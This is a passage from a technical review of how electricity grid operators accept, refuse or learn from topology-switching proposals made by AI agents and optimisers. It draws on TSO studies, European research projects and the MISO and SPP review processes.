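The scores are good, but none measures whether operators accept a strategy. An operator could complete all 11 tasks perfectly and still leave every coupler closed afterwards. The trust score also partly reflects attitudes to AI tools in general. Viebahn and colleagues describe the operators as rather conservative. They had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but they thought AI could be useful in their work.

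The workload score is the most revealing because operators reported no effort, which is unlikely if they were working out unfamiliar strategies. TenneT had adopted a fixed shortlist because new strategies every day risked overwhelming operators. The operators probably either knew the strategies already or could complete the tasks without studying them closely.

The recordings are consistent with this. All three operators followed nearly the same steps in the tool. They found the congested hours, added the proposed strategies to the table, chose one, checked the line loadings and opened the substation drawings of the switching. The only exception was that they sometimes skipped drawings of switching they already knew, so at least some of the actions were familiar. The others may have been too, but Viebahn and colleagues do not say whether the strategies came from the shortlist.

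They acknowledge that the test included no situations in which the tool proposed a weaker solution, so operators could take the best-looking strategy every time without ending up with a poor one. It is also unclear whether using the tool would build trust among people who start with less of it. The lead author had also led the work that introduced GridOptions, and operators may have judged a colleague's tool leniently.

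### Operators reject their own ideas too

For a thesis completed in October 2025, Koster spent the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next in a TenneT control room, watching eight operators and talking with four of them. Security rules forbade recording and photography, so the evidence consists mainly of notes and sketches from a single day.

The most detailed episode is the overload that the forecast had missed. The senior operator, who knew the grid well, tested two ways of rerouting the power and rejected both, then found that isolating part of the grid worked. Distrust of AI cannot explain why two of the three switching ideas were rejected, because they were the operator's own. Researchers who count how often operators refuse an agent's proposals need a baseline of this kind. If operators accept only one proposal in three, the agent may be doing no worse than they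 do themselves.

The operator accepted the third idea even though it meant giving up N-1 security. Koster lists a temporary loss of redundancy among the measures operators normally have available, and this operator followed a procedure to test it. So operators will sometimes take a serious risk if they understand it and know how to manage it. The episode doesn't show whether the same operator would have accepted an unfamiliar split that carried less risk.

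Timing also affects what operators can do with a proposal. Koster found that operators have no time to explore during an emergency. They concentrate on the immediate problem, sometimes watching only the bar charts of line loading, and information about longer-term plans distracts them. They look for causes and test theories when the control room is quieter. This is a problem for agents like the 2020 competition winner, whose "super-human" sequences came in an emergency, when a real operator would have had the least chance to learn from them.

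Even in quieter periods, an operator who likes a plan may not carry it out. Koster reports that operators often wait until closer to the time, when the forecast is more certain. A change in the weather or in electricity prices may clear the congestion before they need to switch anything. So an operator who doesn't use a strategy has not necessarily rejected it.

The later chapters of the thesis present a design for a more collaborative version of GridOptions, in which operators could select several plans and watch how each would perform as new forecasts came in. They could learn quite a lot about an unfamiliar strategy this way without ordering the switching, and Koster expects the comparison to build intuition about which strategies remain effective.

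No operator has tested that expectation. Staff shortages made it impractical to involve operators, so a TenneT researcher and the tool's lead engineer reviewed mock-ups instead. Both liked the idea of following plans over time. The engineer questioned how much control the design gave operators, and thought the optimiser should ideally do the whole job once someone had set its constraints. Leaving the job to the optimiser might produce better strategies, but it would give operators fewer chances to learn by trying out their own.

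### Why an engineer doubted ACAT's advice

The American experiment tested ACAT, an early prototype from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. ACAT recommends steps to prevent the problems that losing one grid element would cause. It uses a neural network and a search through known stable grid states, not reinforcement learning. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that the experiment had one participant, a power-systems research engineer with experience at several utilities and expertise in control-room operation. No serving operators took part, partly because of the pandemic.

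*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), a fuller account of the experiment, describes seven scenarios in a replica control room, on a simulated 118-node grid. The engineer worked through each scenario with and without ACAT, on different days, and always had an operations manual. In five scenarios, the engineer rated ACAT below the manual's procedures on every aspect of trust in the questionnaire. Average ratings in those scenarios ranged from 1.73 to 2.29 out of 5 for ACAT and from 3.00 to 3.33 for the procedures.

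The engineer's main objection was that ACAT recommended cutting off customers too often and raising generation too rarely. Operators cut off customers only as a last resort, and the engineer got through all seven scenarios without doing so. ACAT also identified locations by number, but operators know substations by name, so the engineer had to translate each recommendation before acting on it. Interpreting the advice took longer than carrying out a solution without it.

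Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that advice at odds with common practice lowered trust. The engineer objected because ACAT recommended cutting off customers when gentler measures would do, which is a sound reason to refuse. Every operator knows how to cut off customers, so the objection wasn't to an unfamiliar action. The experiment can't show how people respond to unfamiliar topology actions, because ACAT never recommended line switching and its developers had trained it for a grid with a fixed topology.

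The engineer did not trust ACAT much even when its advice helped. In one easy scenario, the engineer worked with ACAT first and without it a day later. The solution with ACAT disturbed the grid less, although practice should have favoured the second attempt. Its penalty, which adds up switching and changes in generation, was 491 against 568. However, it took 630 seconds instead of 417, and the engineer still trusted the procedures more than ACAT. In four of the other scenarios, the penalty was higher with ACAT, so the engineer had some reason to remain sceptical.

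After the first trial, the engineer rated ACAT about as reliable, competent and understandable as the procedures, but those ratings dropped quickly over the next few trials and then levelled off. The engineer also complained of having too little exposure to ACAT to judge its reliability. More exposure might have led to a better-informed opinion, though not necessarily a more favourable one.

The experiment is also a reason to be careful with the workload score from TenneT. The engineer rated the workload about the same with and without ACAT, but heart-rate measurements suggested harder mental work with ACAT in three of the six scenarios the researchers could analyse, and easier work in only one. The operators who rated the workload of GridOptions at zero may have made an effort they did not notice or did not think worth reporting.

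### Did the engineer learn anything from ACAT?

The engineer learned during the experiment, but apparently not from ACAT. Working without the tool, the engineer took 591 seconds to solve one scenario the first time, then found a much better solution in 194 seconds on a repeat. ACAT was available the third time, but the engineer applied the earlier solution from memory. According to Wenskovitch and colleagues, the engineer attributed the faster times in later trials to knowing the grid better, not to having seen ACAT's recommendations the day before.

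This is one person's account of advice that was often poor, so it is weak evidence about a good agent. But it does show that people who make faster or better decisions after a period with an agent may have improved through practice alone, rather than by learning from the agent.

In another trial, the engineer found a solution that cleared every problem in a test session, but skipped one step when implementing it, confident that the step was unnecessary. Some of the problems remained. An operator could easily do the same with an agent's proposal, and making four of its five changes would be neither accepting nor refusing it.

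### Co-learning in AI4REALNET

AI4REALNET, a European project that includes RTE and TenneT, aims for operators and AI systems to learn from each other. CORDIS's description of the project, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, places this "co-learning" between full human control and full AI control. In that description, people remain involved in each decision, and the system accounts for its own uncertainty and for people's workload and trust.

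Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that an operator and an AI system could work on the same task in parallel and learn by watching each other. Alternatively, the system could offer specific advice that the operator accepts, rejects or changes, and use the response to improve its later advice.

Four kinds of support have been proposed for operators. The system can explain its advice, let operators explore their own ideas, ask questions that prompt them to think, and show them patterns in their own decisions. For example, it could show an operator that they have refused every split at one substation for six months. The operator may have a good reason for this or may never have thought about it.

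GridOptions does not yet work like this, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues want it to prove reliable before TenneT tries closer forms of cooperation. They also say researchers still have to work out how to enable co-learning and smooth feedback.

An agent that learns from refusals may give up on unfamiliar actions too quickly. Suppose operators always accept a familiar action that saves €6,000, while an unfamiliar split would save €10,000 if they accepted it. An agent that maximises expected savings will propose the split only if it estimates the chance of acceptance at above 60%. If operators refuse the first few times, the estimate falls below that level and the agent switches to the familiar action. The operators then never see the split again, so they can't become familiar with it, and the agent gets no evidence that would raise its estimate.

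The agent ends up restricted to familiar actions, although nobody decided to restrict it. Designers could prevent this by continuing to show the split beside the familiar action, with its extra saving and the results of its safety checks. They could also ask operators why they refused the split. If an operator says it overloads a transformer, the agent should become less likely to propose it in similar conditions. If the operator had no time to check it, the agent should propose it earlier in the day.

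AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* sets out two validation campaigns in simulated environments. According to CORDIS, the project has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios across power grids, railways and air traffic. The indicators include measures of co-learning and of long-term effects on people. Slides published by LF Energy show that the team planned to integrate the software components at RTE in April 2026 and to release new versions in September 2026 and March 2027.

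The project does not seem to have published results from operators yet. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often operators accept familiar and unfamiliar topology actions either, although TSOs may have unpublished results. It is reasonable to hope that operators learn from agents, since they acquire much of their skill on the job, but nobody has shown that they later use an agent's ideas without its help.

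### An experiment to measure acceptance and learning

Researchers could measure both acceptance and learning in a training simulator that reproduces the operators' own grid. A synthetic grid would not do, because every action on it would be new to them. A reinforcement-learning agent would supply the proposals, and the experiment could run in five steps:

1. The researchers use switching records and interviews to find out which actions each operator knows. An action that one operator has used for years may be new to a colleague.
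2. They pair each unfamiliar proposal with a familiar one that has a similar effect, carries a similar risk and needs about as much switching. Otherwise, operators might refuse the unfamiliar proposals simply because they were more complicated.
3. They add flawed proposals of both kinds, such as a split that causes an overload if there is slightly more wind than forecast. An operator who accepts everything should not get a good score.
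4. Operators accept, change, postpone or refuse each proposal and give a reason. The researchers also record how long they take and what they check.
5. About six weeks later, the operators face new situations without the agent. The researchers record whether they use the actions it had proposed.

For the last step, only half of the operators should have seen any given unfamiliar action, so that the other half can provide the comparison that the ACAT experiment lacked. If operators who had seen an action used it in 12 of 24 later situations, and the other operators used it in 4 of 24, the difference of 33 percentage points would estimate how much operators learned from the proposals beyond what they would have learned through practice.

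The later situations have to be new, because the engineer in the ACAT experiment solved a repeated scenario from memory. The action should be harmful in some of them, for example because the wind has changed direction. An operator who understands the split will not use it then, but one who has only memorised it may.

Acceptance and learning need not go together. Operators might accept an agent's splits every day but never think of using one when the agent is unavailable, which would be reliance rather than learning. An operator might also refuse a split, think it over, and use it a month later. If a study measured only acceptance, the first case would look like a success and the second like a failure.

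Finding enough operators would be the main practical problem. If TenneT's eight senior operators each judged 12 proposals, three of each kind (familiar and sound, familiar and flawed, unfamiliar and sound, unfamiliar and flawed), there would be 24 decisions of each kind. At ten minutes per decision, roughly the length of a trial in the ACAT experiment, this would take each operator two hours. If, among the sound proposals, they accepted 19 of the 24 familiar ones and 12 of the 24 unfamiliar ones, the gap of 29 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 26 points, or more if each operator tended to answer the same way throughout.

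An experiment of that size could therefore detect only a very large difference. Measuring a gap of ten points to within ten points would take about 160 decisions of each kind, or more than 50 operators at three decisions each, so several TSOs would have to take part. Operators at TenneT share a room and hand over to one another between shifts, so anyone who liked a new split would probably tell the next crew about it. With several TSOs, the researchers could avoid much of this problem by showing a given action to everyone at one TSO and to nobody at another, provided that both grids offered a similar opportunity to use it.

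They should also vary the time available, giving operators an hour for some proposals, as in day-ahead planning, and 15 minutes for others. If operators accepted sound unfamiliar actions almost as often as familiar ones when they had an hour, but refused most of them when they had 15 minutes, the obstacle would be a lack of time to check the actions rather than a dislike of new ones. That would support restricting agents to familiar actions in real-time operation but not in day-ahead planning.

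## European operators' objections: constraints the software does not model

Even an operator who has plenty of time and is open to new ideas may be right to refuse an unfamiliar action, because the software may have ignored something that matters on the real grid. InnOpTEM, a German research project that ran from 2022 to 2025, tried to find out what software has to take into account. Lichtinghagen, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *InnOpTEM*, describe four methods the project developed for choosing topology actions. Three were forms of optimisation and the fourth used several reinforcement-learning agents. In workshops, planners and control-room operators from all four German TSOs helped set the requirements and later assessed results.

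Westerbeck and colleagues interviewed experts for CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, and asked why they would refuse a topology. The resulting list of constraints covers line currents and voltages, as well as keeping switching to a minimum and coordinating with neighbouring grids.

*Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 constraints, only four of which optimisation software can handle directly. The four are current and voltage limits on the TSO's own grid, the same limits on adjoining grids, keeping the grid connected, and scheduled equipment outages. The other ten are harder to include because they are matters of degree, follow complicated rules or need data that planners don't have.

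TSOs meet many of these constraints by staying in the reference topology, which has operated safely for years. Once they leave it, they have to check everything again. Operators therefore prefer familiar topologies not only out of habit but also because most of the checks are already done.

### Electrical limits that a load-flow study misses

When a line touches a tree, current flows into the fault from every generator with a path to it. A circuit breaker can interrupt this short-circuit current only up to a limit. If each of two busbars would feed 30 kA into a fault, closing the coupler between them could raise the total to about 60 kA, too much for a breaker rated at 50 kA. Opening a coupler reduces the current, but the protection equipment may not trip if the current is too low. An ordinary load-flow study reveals neither problem because it does not simulate short circuits.

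Opening a coupler can also make it hard to close again. The voltage on each busbar rises and falls 50 times a second, and two separated busbars can drift slightly out of step, by an amount engineers call the voltage angle. In the triangle of substations A, B and C, splitting C leaves lines A–C and C–B idle, so one busbar at C is in step with A and the other with B. The angle across the open coupler is then the full angle between A and B, which grows with the power on line A–B. Closing a coupler across a large angle causes a surge that can damage equipment, so operators who split C in the morning might be unable to rejoin it in the evening.

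Software can limit the angle across an open coupler. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems* (Donkiewicz, Gaul and Lübbecke, 2026) describes an InnOpTEM optimiser that applies such a limit to every open coupler and tightens it if the plan closes the coupler in the next time step.

Another gap is faults inside a substation, such as a busbar fault, which disconnects everything attached to that busbar. If software assigns lines to busbars only to steer power, it may put both circuits of an important connection on the same busbar, where one fault would remove both. Rajaei and Cremer (2026), in *Security-Constrained Substation Reconfiguration Considering Busbar and Coupler Contingencies*, note that existing methods neglect the security of the substation's own layout. Donkiewicz and colleagues' model puts parallel lines on different busbars, but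 Lichtinghagen and colleagues still want operators to check for busbar faults. They also want checks on short-circuit currents and on power that a split might push into lower-voltage grids.

### Switching order, wear and people's time

Switching between two safe topologies can be unsafe if the steps are done in the wrong order. Suppose substation A sends only 30 MW to substation B at night, and the power flows through substation C because line A–B is out of service. Operators want to reconnect A–B and split C. Reconnecting the line first keeps B supplied throughout, but splitting C first blacks B out. Software that compares only the starting and final topologies would not detect this difference.

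*Optimal Topology Transition* (2022) tested simple switching orders on a simulated 39-bus grid. Depending on the method, between a quarter and about half of the transitions broke an operating limit partway through. For more than 20% of transitions, no order of the necessary switching steps was safe. In those cases, operators would have needed extra temporary switching or a different final topology.

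Breaker wear depends on how often an agent switches. Jendrian, Tonkoski and Krybus (2026), in *Methoden der Erklärbarkeit von Reinforcement Learning Modellen zur Topologieoptimierung in Übertragungsnetzen*, tested a reinforcement-learning agent on a model of one German control zone, without operators. In a simulation of 25 December, the agent kept 12 to 21 of the 40 couplers open, whereas TenneT's GridOptions tool allows at most three. It operated one coupler 57 times that day. At that rate, a breaker good for 20,000 operations would wear out in less than a year. If operators opened and closed it once a day, it would last 27 years. Han and colleagues' relaxed view of wear is reasonable only for an agent that switches rarely.

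The agent's plan reduced the average maximum line loading from 109% to 86%, but not all of its switching helped. Jendrian and colleagues closed each coupler in turn and recalculated the loading. Closing any one of four couplers among the ten they ranked as most influential would have reduced the loading slightly, so an operator who refused to open one of those four would have been right even by the agent's main measure of success.

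Unusual topologies also take up people's time. Planners have to study them, operators have to carry out the switching, and maintenance crews may have to be available. A split that works today may clash with a line outage planned for tomorrow.

Grid restoration is rarely needed, but unfamiliar topologies could delay it. After a blackout, a TSO rebuilds its grid in prepared steps, beginning with power stations that can start without an outside supply. If six substations were in configurations that the restoration plan did not anticipate, staff would have to identify and correct them before following the plan. An agent whose training episodes end at the blackout cannot learn to account for this delay.

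### When refusal is the right decision

Suppose an unfamiliar action would save €15,000 but would cause €10 million of damage if it broke a constraint that nobody had checked. Accepting such actions unchecked saves money on average only if fewer than about one in 670 breaks a constraint. If there is no time for a check, operators should refuse, even though most refused actions would have been harmless.

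When operators have enough time, an easy, reliable check is worth running even if most proposals fail it. Refusing a proposal without checking it then makes sense only if the likely saving is small or operators already know of a serious flaw.

For InnOpTEM, Donkiewicz and colleagues presented seven solutions from their optimiser in workshops with all four German TSOs. The solutions included line switching and substation reconfiguration. Operating staff considered all seven plausible on a first assessment, and all later passed the TSOs' full alternating-current load-flow checks.

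So these operators did not dismiss topologies merely because a computer had found them. But they could call a topology "plausible" without being ready to order the switching, and they said further assessment would be necessary. The researchers had also selected which solutions to show them. Even if the seven had been a random sample, finding all of them plausible would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 35%.

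The staff's main reservation was that some actions might not be worth the effort, for example because operators would have to coordinate with power plant staff. This objection can be correct even when an action is safe. Its strength also varies with conditions, since a phone call that is easy on a quiet afternoon may be a nuisance during a storm.

One of the optimiser's unusual proposals opened two couplers and divided a substation into three nodes. German substations can have up to five busbars, but operators normally split them into two nodes at most. The proposal was for a forecast hour in which a single failure would have loaded two circuits to 132% and 130%. The three-way split lowered these loadings to 107% and 110%. Combined with redispatch, it cut the calculated redispatch cost by 20.4% compared with using no topology actions.

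The voltage difference across the opened couplers reached 14.2 kV after a failure, just under the study's limit of 15 kV. An operator would have good reason to check such a small margin closely, and the project's final report requires an operator assessment before anyone implements the split. Donkiewicz and colleagues argue that operators find it hard to trust new topologies because they have little time to check all the constraints. Better software for checking constraints might therefore increase acceptance more than a better method of searching for topologies.

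Asking operators for their reasons, as the CIGRE interviews did, lets developers build the constraints into the next version. The interviews could still miss constraints that none of the topologies shown violated, and an expert might give a technical reason for a habit. Developers could check whether a stated reason is the real one by adding the constraint, rerunning the search and seeing whether the same expert accepts the new result.

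Donkiewicz and colleagues' model includes several limits of this kind, such as a minimum time before operators can reverse a switching action. It also caps the number of switches that may differ from their default state, partly to keep the topology familiar. The cap counts every departure equally, unlike a penalty for unfamiliar actions, so five departures that operators know well use up more of the allowance than one they have never seen.

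### From 76 actions to ten

Operators can also edit a plan instead of refusing it. Gardner and colleagues built a prototype interface in which a user can confirm, change, add or forbid topology actions and then run the optimisation again. For each hour, the user can fix the topology, limit the software to a few options or leave the choice open. The prototype recalculates only what an edit affects, so several rounds of edits are practical.

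The optimiser was tested on a simulated 120-bus grid modelled on the German transmission grid expected in 2037. It planned topology actions for midnight to noon on a day in late December. Its first plan reduced the objective by 47.3% compared with using no topology actions. The objective reflects the cost of congestion management but includes an extra penalty for curtailing wind and solar power, so the reduction is not a saving in euros.

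The plan used four topologies, numbered 28, 35, 46 and 48:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser's plan | 28 | 48 | 48 | 46 | 35 | 28 | 46 | 28 | 28 | 46 | 28 | 46 |
| Edited plan | 48′ | 48′ | 48′ | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 |

The first plan changes the topology nine times and needs 76 topology actions, counting each substation or line once per change. Gardner and colleagues did not expect operators to accept so much switching and checking.

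From hour six, the plan swaps between topologies 28 and 46 five times. Each swap takes ten actions, so the swaps account for 50 of the 76 actions. The researchers suspected that the two topologies had much the same effect, so they tried using only one of them for the last seven hours. The objective rose by no more than 0.5% with either one, and they kept topology 46, which was slightly better.

They then replaced topology 35 with 46 in hour five, and topology 28 with 48 in hour one. Finally, they changed one substation in topology 48 to match its configuration in the other topologies, which avoided moving three connections between busbars. The optimiser could not have chosen the resulting topology, 48′, because it was not on its list.

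The edited plan has ten actions, 86.8% fewer than the original, and its objective is only 0.2% worse. Almost all of the benefit survived.

Gardner and colleagues call the process "operator-guided", but they name no TSO staff as participants. All five work at the same institute at RWTH Aachen University, and they seem to have made the operator's judgements themselves. They are probably right that 76 actions would be unacceptable, but they did not ask an operator whether ten would be acceptable.

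An operator might well object that all ten actions fall at the same moment, 3 a.m., and would need a safe switching order. The count of ten also leaves out any switching needed to enter the first topology at midnight and leave the last one at noon. The prototype's interface did not yet display short-circuit currents or the flows after the most severe single failure.

A small penalty for each action would probably have eliminated the swaps between 28 and 46 automatically, so the case does not prove that removing the excess switching takes human expertise. Adjusting a single substation to create 48′ is better evidence of what a person can add, because it required noticing that a slightly worse configuration would save a lot of work.

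Editing a proposed set of actions is risky because actions that work well together can be harmful separately. Donkiewicz and colleagues examined 107 synthetic cases in which the best solution used two switching actions. In 28 of them, at least one of the two would have raised costs if used alone, even with redispatch adjusted for it. An operator who accepts only the familiar action in such a pair may do worse than one who refuses both. The software therefore needs to recalculate after every edit, as Gardner and colleagues' prototype does.

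### Offering simpler alternatives from the start

Software could reduce this editing by offering operators plans of different complexity. The optimiser in Westerbeck and colleagues' May 2026 paper does this with a method called MAP-Elites. It sorts candidate topologies into 552 cells by how many lines they disconnect (up to two), how many substations they split (up to three) and how many connections they move between busbars (up to 45).

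The software creates candidates by randomly adding, removing or replacing actions, or by combining two existing topologies. Each candidate competes only with others in its own cell, so a simple topology can stay in the collection even if a more complicated one relieves the grid better. The software then runs full alternating-current checks on a selection of the results. On one of the two real grids in the study, only 16.9% of the candidates passed.

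The best topologies at several levels of complexity on that grid compared as follows. Overload is the sum, across lines, of how far each line would exceed its limit under the single failure that is worst for it.

| Topology | Remaining overload |
|---|---|
| Starting topology | 2,637 MW |
| One line disconnected | 1,416 MW |
| Two lines disconnected | 918 MW |
| Two lines disconnected and two substations split | 905 MW |

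The two splits in the last row reduce the overload by only another 13 MW, barely more than a typical forecast error. Westerbeck and colleagues expect operators to prefer the simpler topology at 918 MW, because every additional action adds risk and needs good justification.

That is the researchers' own judgement. Planners at the two TSOs are still evaluating the tool, and the paper reports no comments from them. In the CIGRE interviews, which involved some of the same researchers, experts discussed operational constraints but did not evaluate this optimiser.

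On the other grid, no single split or disconnection gave an acceptable result. The simplest solutions either split two substations or split one and disconnected two lines, and they reduced the overload from 1,269 MW to about 160 MW. These actions helped only in combination, so an operator who insisted on one change at a time would have found nothing useful.

The optimiser leaves short-circuit and stability studies to the TSO. If it finishes within its 15-minute target, German planners would have about 30 minutes left for topology, and Belgian planners less than 15. They would have to choose a proposal and study it in that time, so a short list with a few simple options would be more useful to them than the full collection.

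### How much could unfamiliar actions add?

The software's value depends on what operators and planners already achieve without it. In *Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid*, Preuschoff, Fester and colleagues (2024) applied an optimiser to real German planning data. In their example results, it reduced the objective by up to 50.7%. The topology actions the TSOs had planned for the day ahead achieved about 70% of that reduction with much less effort.

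If the objective is 100 without any topology actions, existing practice lowers it to about 65 and the optimiser lowers it to about 49. The optimiser's result is nearly a quarter below that of existing practice. That would be a substantial improvement, but far less than the 50.7% reduction relative to taking no topology actions.

The result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because the optimiser accounted for only some of the constraints that Preuschoff and colleagues had identified. When they required topologies to stay in place for a minimum time, the proposals became more practical but, in these examples, performed worse than the actions that human planners had chosen.

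Unfamiliar actions may account for only part of the gap. Some of it could come from timing familiar actions better or coordinating them better with redispatch. Measuring the contribution of unfamiliar actions would require rerunning the optimiser with only the actions in the TSOs' switching records. If that run achieved 45 of the possible 51 points, for example, unfamiliar actions would account for about six.

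The 70% figure is hard to reconcile with de Jong and colleagues' description of TSOs' use of topology control as "minimal". German TSOs may be unusual, because the law requires them to prioritize network measures, such as switching, over redispatch. TSOs could also get most of the benefit from a tiny fraction of the available topologies, if experience has led operators to the good ones.

Results from a larger sample suggest that the potential to reduce redispatch varies greatly. Donkiewicz and colleagues ran an earlier version of their optimiser on 71 past days, allowing it to open at most five lines but not to reconfigure substations. It reduced simulated redispatch volume by about 7% compared with no topology optimisation. This is not an additional reduction over current practice, because they did not compare the results with the TSOs' real actions. They left out that comparison partly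 because operators had more accurate forecasts during the day and partly because the model omitted some of the constraints operators faced.

Researchers usually test reinforcement-learning agents by comparing them with doing nothing or with other programs. An agent could do very well in these comparisons while mostly rediscovering actions that planners already use. A TSO would learn more by comparing the agent's topology with the one its own planners chose for the same day, using the same forecast and constraints.

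## MISO and SPP: accepting unusual switching through a formal review

Two US organisations spare operators some of this checking by having engineers review switching actions proposed by outsiders before they reach a control room. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) announced its review process in 2023, and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) won approval for a similar one in August 2026. Neither process involves reinforcement learning. People submit the proposals, often with help from optimisation software, and real operators carry out the ones that pass. Published accounts of the organisations' decisions do not report what the operators thought.

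MISO and SPP each run a wholesale electricity market and oversee the grid across many central states. Other companies own the lines and do the switching. US documents call these companies transmission owners or transmission operators, depending on their role. This section calls them transmission companies to avoid confusion with the people in the control room.

These companies already switch lines and split substations to keep the grid secure. Alliant Energy (2023), a Midwestern utility, says this happens every day across MISO. According to EPRI's 2024 fact sheet *Transmission Topology Optimization*, staff usually record such changes in operating guides. The new processes add proposals from outside the control room, made mainly to save money.

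### How MISO reviews a proposal

Strategic Partnerships, a consultancy, outlined MISO's process in September 2026. With details from other sources, the steps are:

1. A company registered in MISO's market proposes a specific switching action to relieve a costly bottleneck. It may hire a software vendor to find one. MISO can also propose changes itself.
2. MISO and the affected transmission company check whether the action is reliable.
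3. MISO separately studies the effect on the market, to make sure the action lowers total costs rather than moving the congestion elsewhere.
4. If MISO and every affected transmission company agree, the action becomes an operating guide. The guide tells operators which connections to open, when to do it and when to restore the normal arrangement.
5. Operators carry out the action only if conditions on the day make it safe.

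The operating guide turns an outsider's idea into the kind of instruction operators already follow. Operators still have to check that the guide's conditions apply and that nothing unusual makes the switching unsafe that day, but they don't have to work out from scratch what the action would do.

Each guide sets its own end point for a change, so there is no standard duration. Most of MISO's 2024 changes dealt with congestion caused by equipment outages, so the natural time to reverse them was when the equipment returned to service.

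According to EPRI, a proposal can fail the reliability check for reasons also seen in Europe, such as overloads and short-circuit limits, or because it would make customers' or generators' connections less reliable. MISO gives a reason for each rejection, according to answers that ESIG, an association of energy engineers, published after a webinar (ESIG, 2025). There seems to be no public tally of those reasons.

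A transmission company can also have little incentive to agree. In the same answers, ITC, which owns lines in MISO's region, says it receives no direct financial reward for making these changes and supports them because its customers benefit. A more cautious company could reasonably question taking on the extra work and risk when most of the savings go to others.

### How many proposals succeed

*Topology Optimization for Reliable and Efficient Congestion Management* (Ruiz, 2025) gives figures for 2024. Ruiz heads NewGrid, which sells topology software, and presented the figures with EDF Renewables, a wind and solar developer that campaigns for such review processes. The later figures come from Strategic Partnerships and Utility Dive, and MISO itself estimated the savings.

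| Period | Proposals submitted | Approved | Estimated savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 21 | 6 | $21 million |
| 2025 | – | 8 | $113 million |
| 2026, to mid-August | – | – | $95 million |

MISO made two more of the 2024 changes for reliability reasons, which leaves 13 proposals. These should not all be counted as refusals. Asked at the webinar why MISO had rejected certain proposals, the presenters said that many had not been rejected outright. They explained that there had been too little time to develop and evaluate them, or that the change had come late in the event it was meant to help with.

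Strategic Partnerships reports that MISO implemented five of the 21 proposals, not six. Both figures could be right if MISO approved a change but never needed it, for instance because the company cancelled the outage that would have caused the congestion.

Savings grew more than fivefold from 2024 to 2025, although MISO approved only two more proposals. Savings evidently depend more on choosing actions that relieve expensive bottlenecks than on the number of actions. Potomac Economics' *2024 State of the Market Report for the MISO Electricity Markets* (2025) puts the value of MISO's real-time congestion in 2024 at $1.8 billion. That year's savings were only about 1% of this amount.

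The actions can be very simple. On 26 February 2025, congestion on one part of MISO's grid was forcing wind farms to cut their output. NewGrid's software had found that opening a single transformer would redirect about 10% of the flow. Ruiz's price maps show heavy congestion at 4:10 p.m. and none five minutes later, and the bottleneck stayed clear for the rest of the day. An operator could understand that action far more easily than the five-substation combinations of Baidu's competition agent.

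The approval figures are limited evidence about unfamiliar actions, because none of the accounts reports how many of the approved changes were new to the operators who made them. Proposers can also avoid submitting the strangest ideas, since the webinar's presenters include familiarity and a low number of actions among their selection criteria. MISO's record shows that a control room will use switching ideas from outside its own routine, but it doesn't establish that operators accept topologies they have never seen.

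### SPP's plan

SPP oversees the grid in all or part of 17 states, from north Texas to North Dakota. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US wholesale markets, approved SPP's plan for reviewing switching changes on 19 August 2026, to start on 1 October. SPP and companies in the market can propose changes. SPP then studies the effects on reliability, production costs and the contracts companies hold against congestion costs. The local transmission company makes its own assessment and can reject the change on reliability grounds.

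Southwest Power Pool's *Economic Topology Optimization Process* (2025) gives the detailed rules as of September 2025. SPP applied to FERC eight months later, so some of the numbers may have changed. A request should normally involve one substation or one piece of equipment, such as a line or transformer. The proposer names the equipment, its new state, and either how long the change is expected to last or the conditions for using it.

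SPP tests the economics on at least three days or scenarios. If C is the production cost without the change and S is the saving, the change passes when

S ≥ $500,000, or when S ≥ $100,000 and S ≥ 0.05 × C.

The change must save at least $200,000 (5%) when production costs $4 million, but $500,000 (2.5%) is enough when production costs $20 million.

The change has to pass in every case studied. A change that saved $900,000, $700,000 and $40,000 in three cases would fail because of the third, even though its average saving would be almost $550,000. A reinforcement-learning agent trained to maximise its average reward could easily choose such an action. SPP's rule selects actions that work under a range of conditions, which also makes them easier for operators to learn.

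If a proposal passes SPP's own tests, the transmission company may apply "subjective criteria" as well as measurable ones, to allow for unforeseen reliability concerns. Experienced staff can therefore raise constraints that the software does not model, but they can also refuse an action merely because it is unfamiliar, and the rules do not require them to explain why. The rules also do not specify whether control-room operators or office engineers make the judgement.

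The rules also limit how much unusual switching operators face:

| Limit in the 2025 rules | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests from one market participant | 1 a month |
| Requests analysed in one transmission company's area | 1 a month, or more if SPP and the company agree |
| Studies, including repeat studies of changes already made | 6 a month |
| Changes in force at once | Generally 3 |

With only three changes across 17 states, few control rooms would have to handle more than one. Whenever conditions shift, SPP and the transmission company can review a change and return the grid to its normal state.

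### Support and possible objections

Utility Dive names several supporters of SPP's plan at FERC, including two industry groups, the utility Evergy, and Enel and EDF, which own wind and solar farms. It mentions no objectors. SPP developed the plan with its members, so it may have settled most disagreements beforehand. Transmission companies also had little reason to object, since the process lets them refuse.

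In FERC's *Docket No. ER26-2592-000* (2026), Commissioner David Rosner, who supported the approval, writes that topology optimisation is "no magic wand" and that the grid still needs investment. The presenters at ESIG's webinar likewise described switching as a bridge until planned upgrades are ready. These statements are relevant to a possible objection that cheap switching might become an excuse not to build new lines.

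Rosner also writes that SPP's 2018 pilot "resulted in" savings of $18–44 million a year. Other accounts describe these as potential savings, calculated from past congestion. They would amount to 1–3% of SPP's congestion costs, which have averaged about $1.6 billion a year. MISO's experience is better evidence that the approach works in practice.

EPRI also notes that a change that lowers total costs can still reduce the income of particular power plants or raise prices for particular customers. Operators cannot settle disputes over these effects during a shift. A review beforehand can at least identify who would be worse off, and SPP's requirement to study congestion contracts partly does this.

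### Could a learning agent use the same route?

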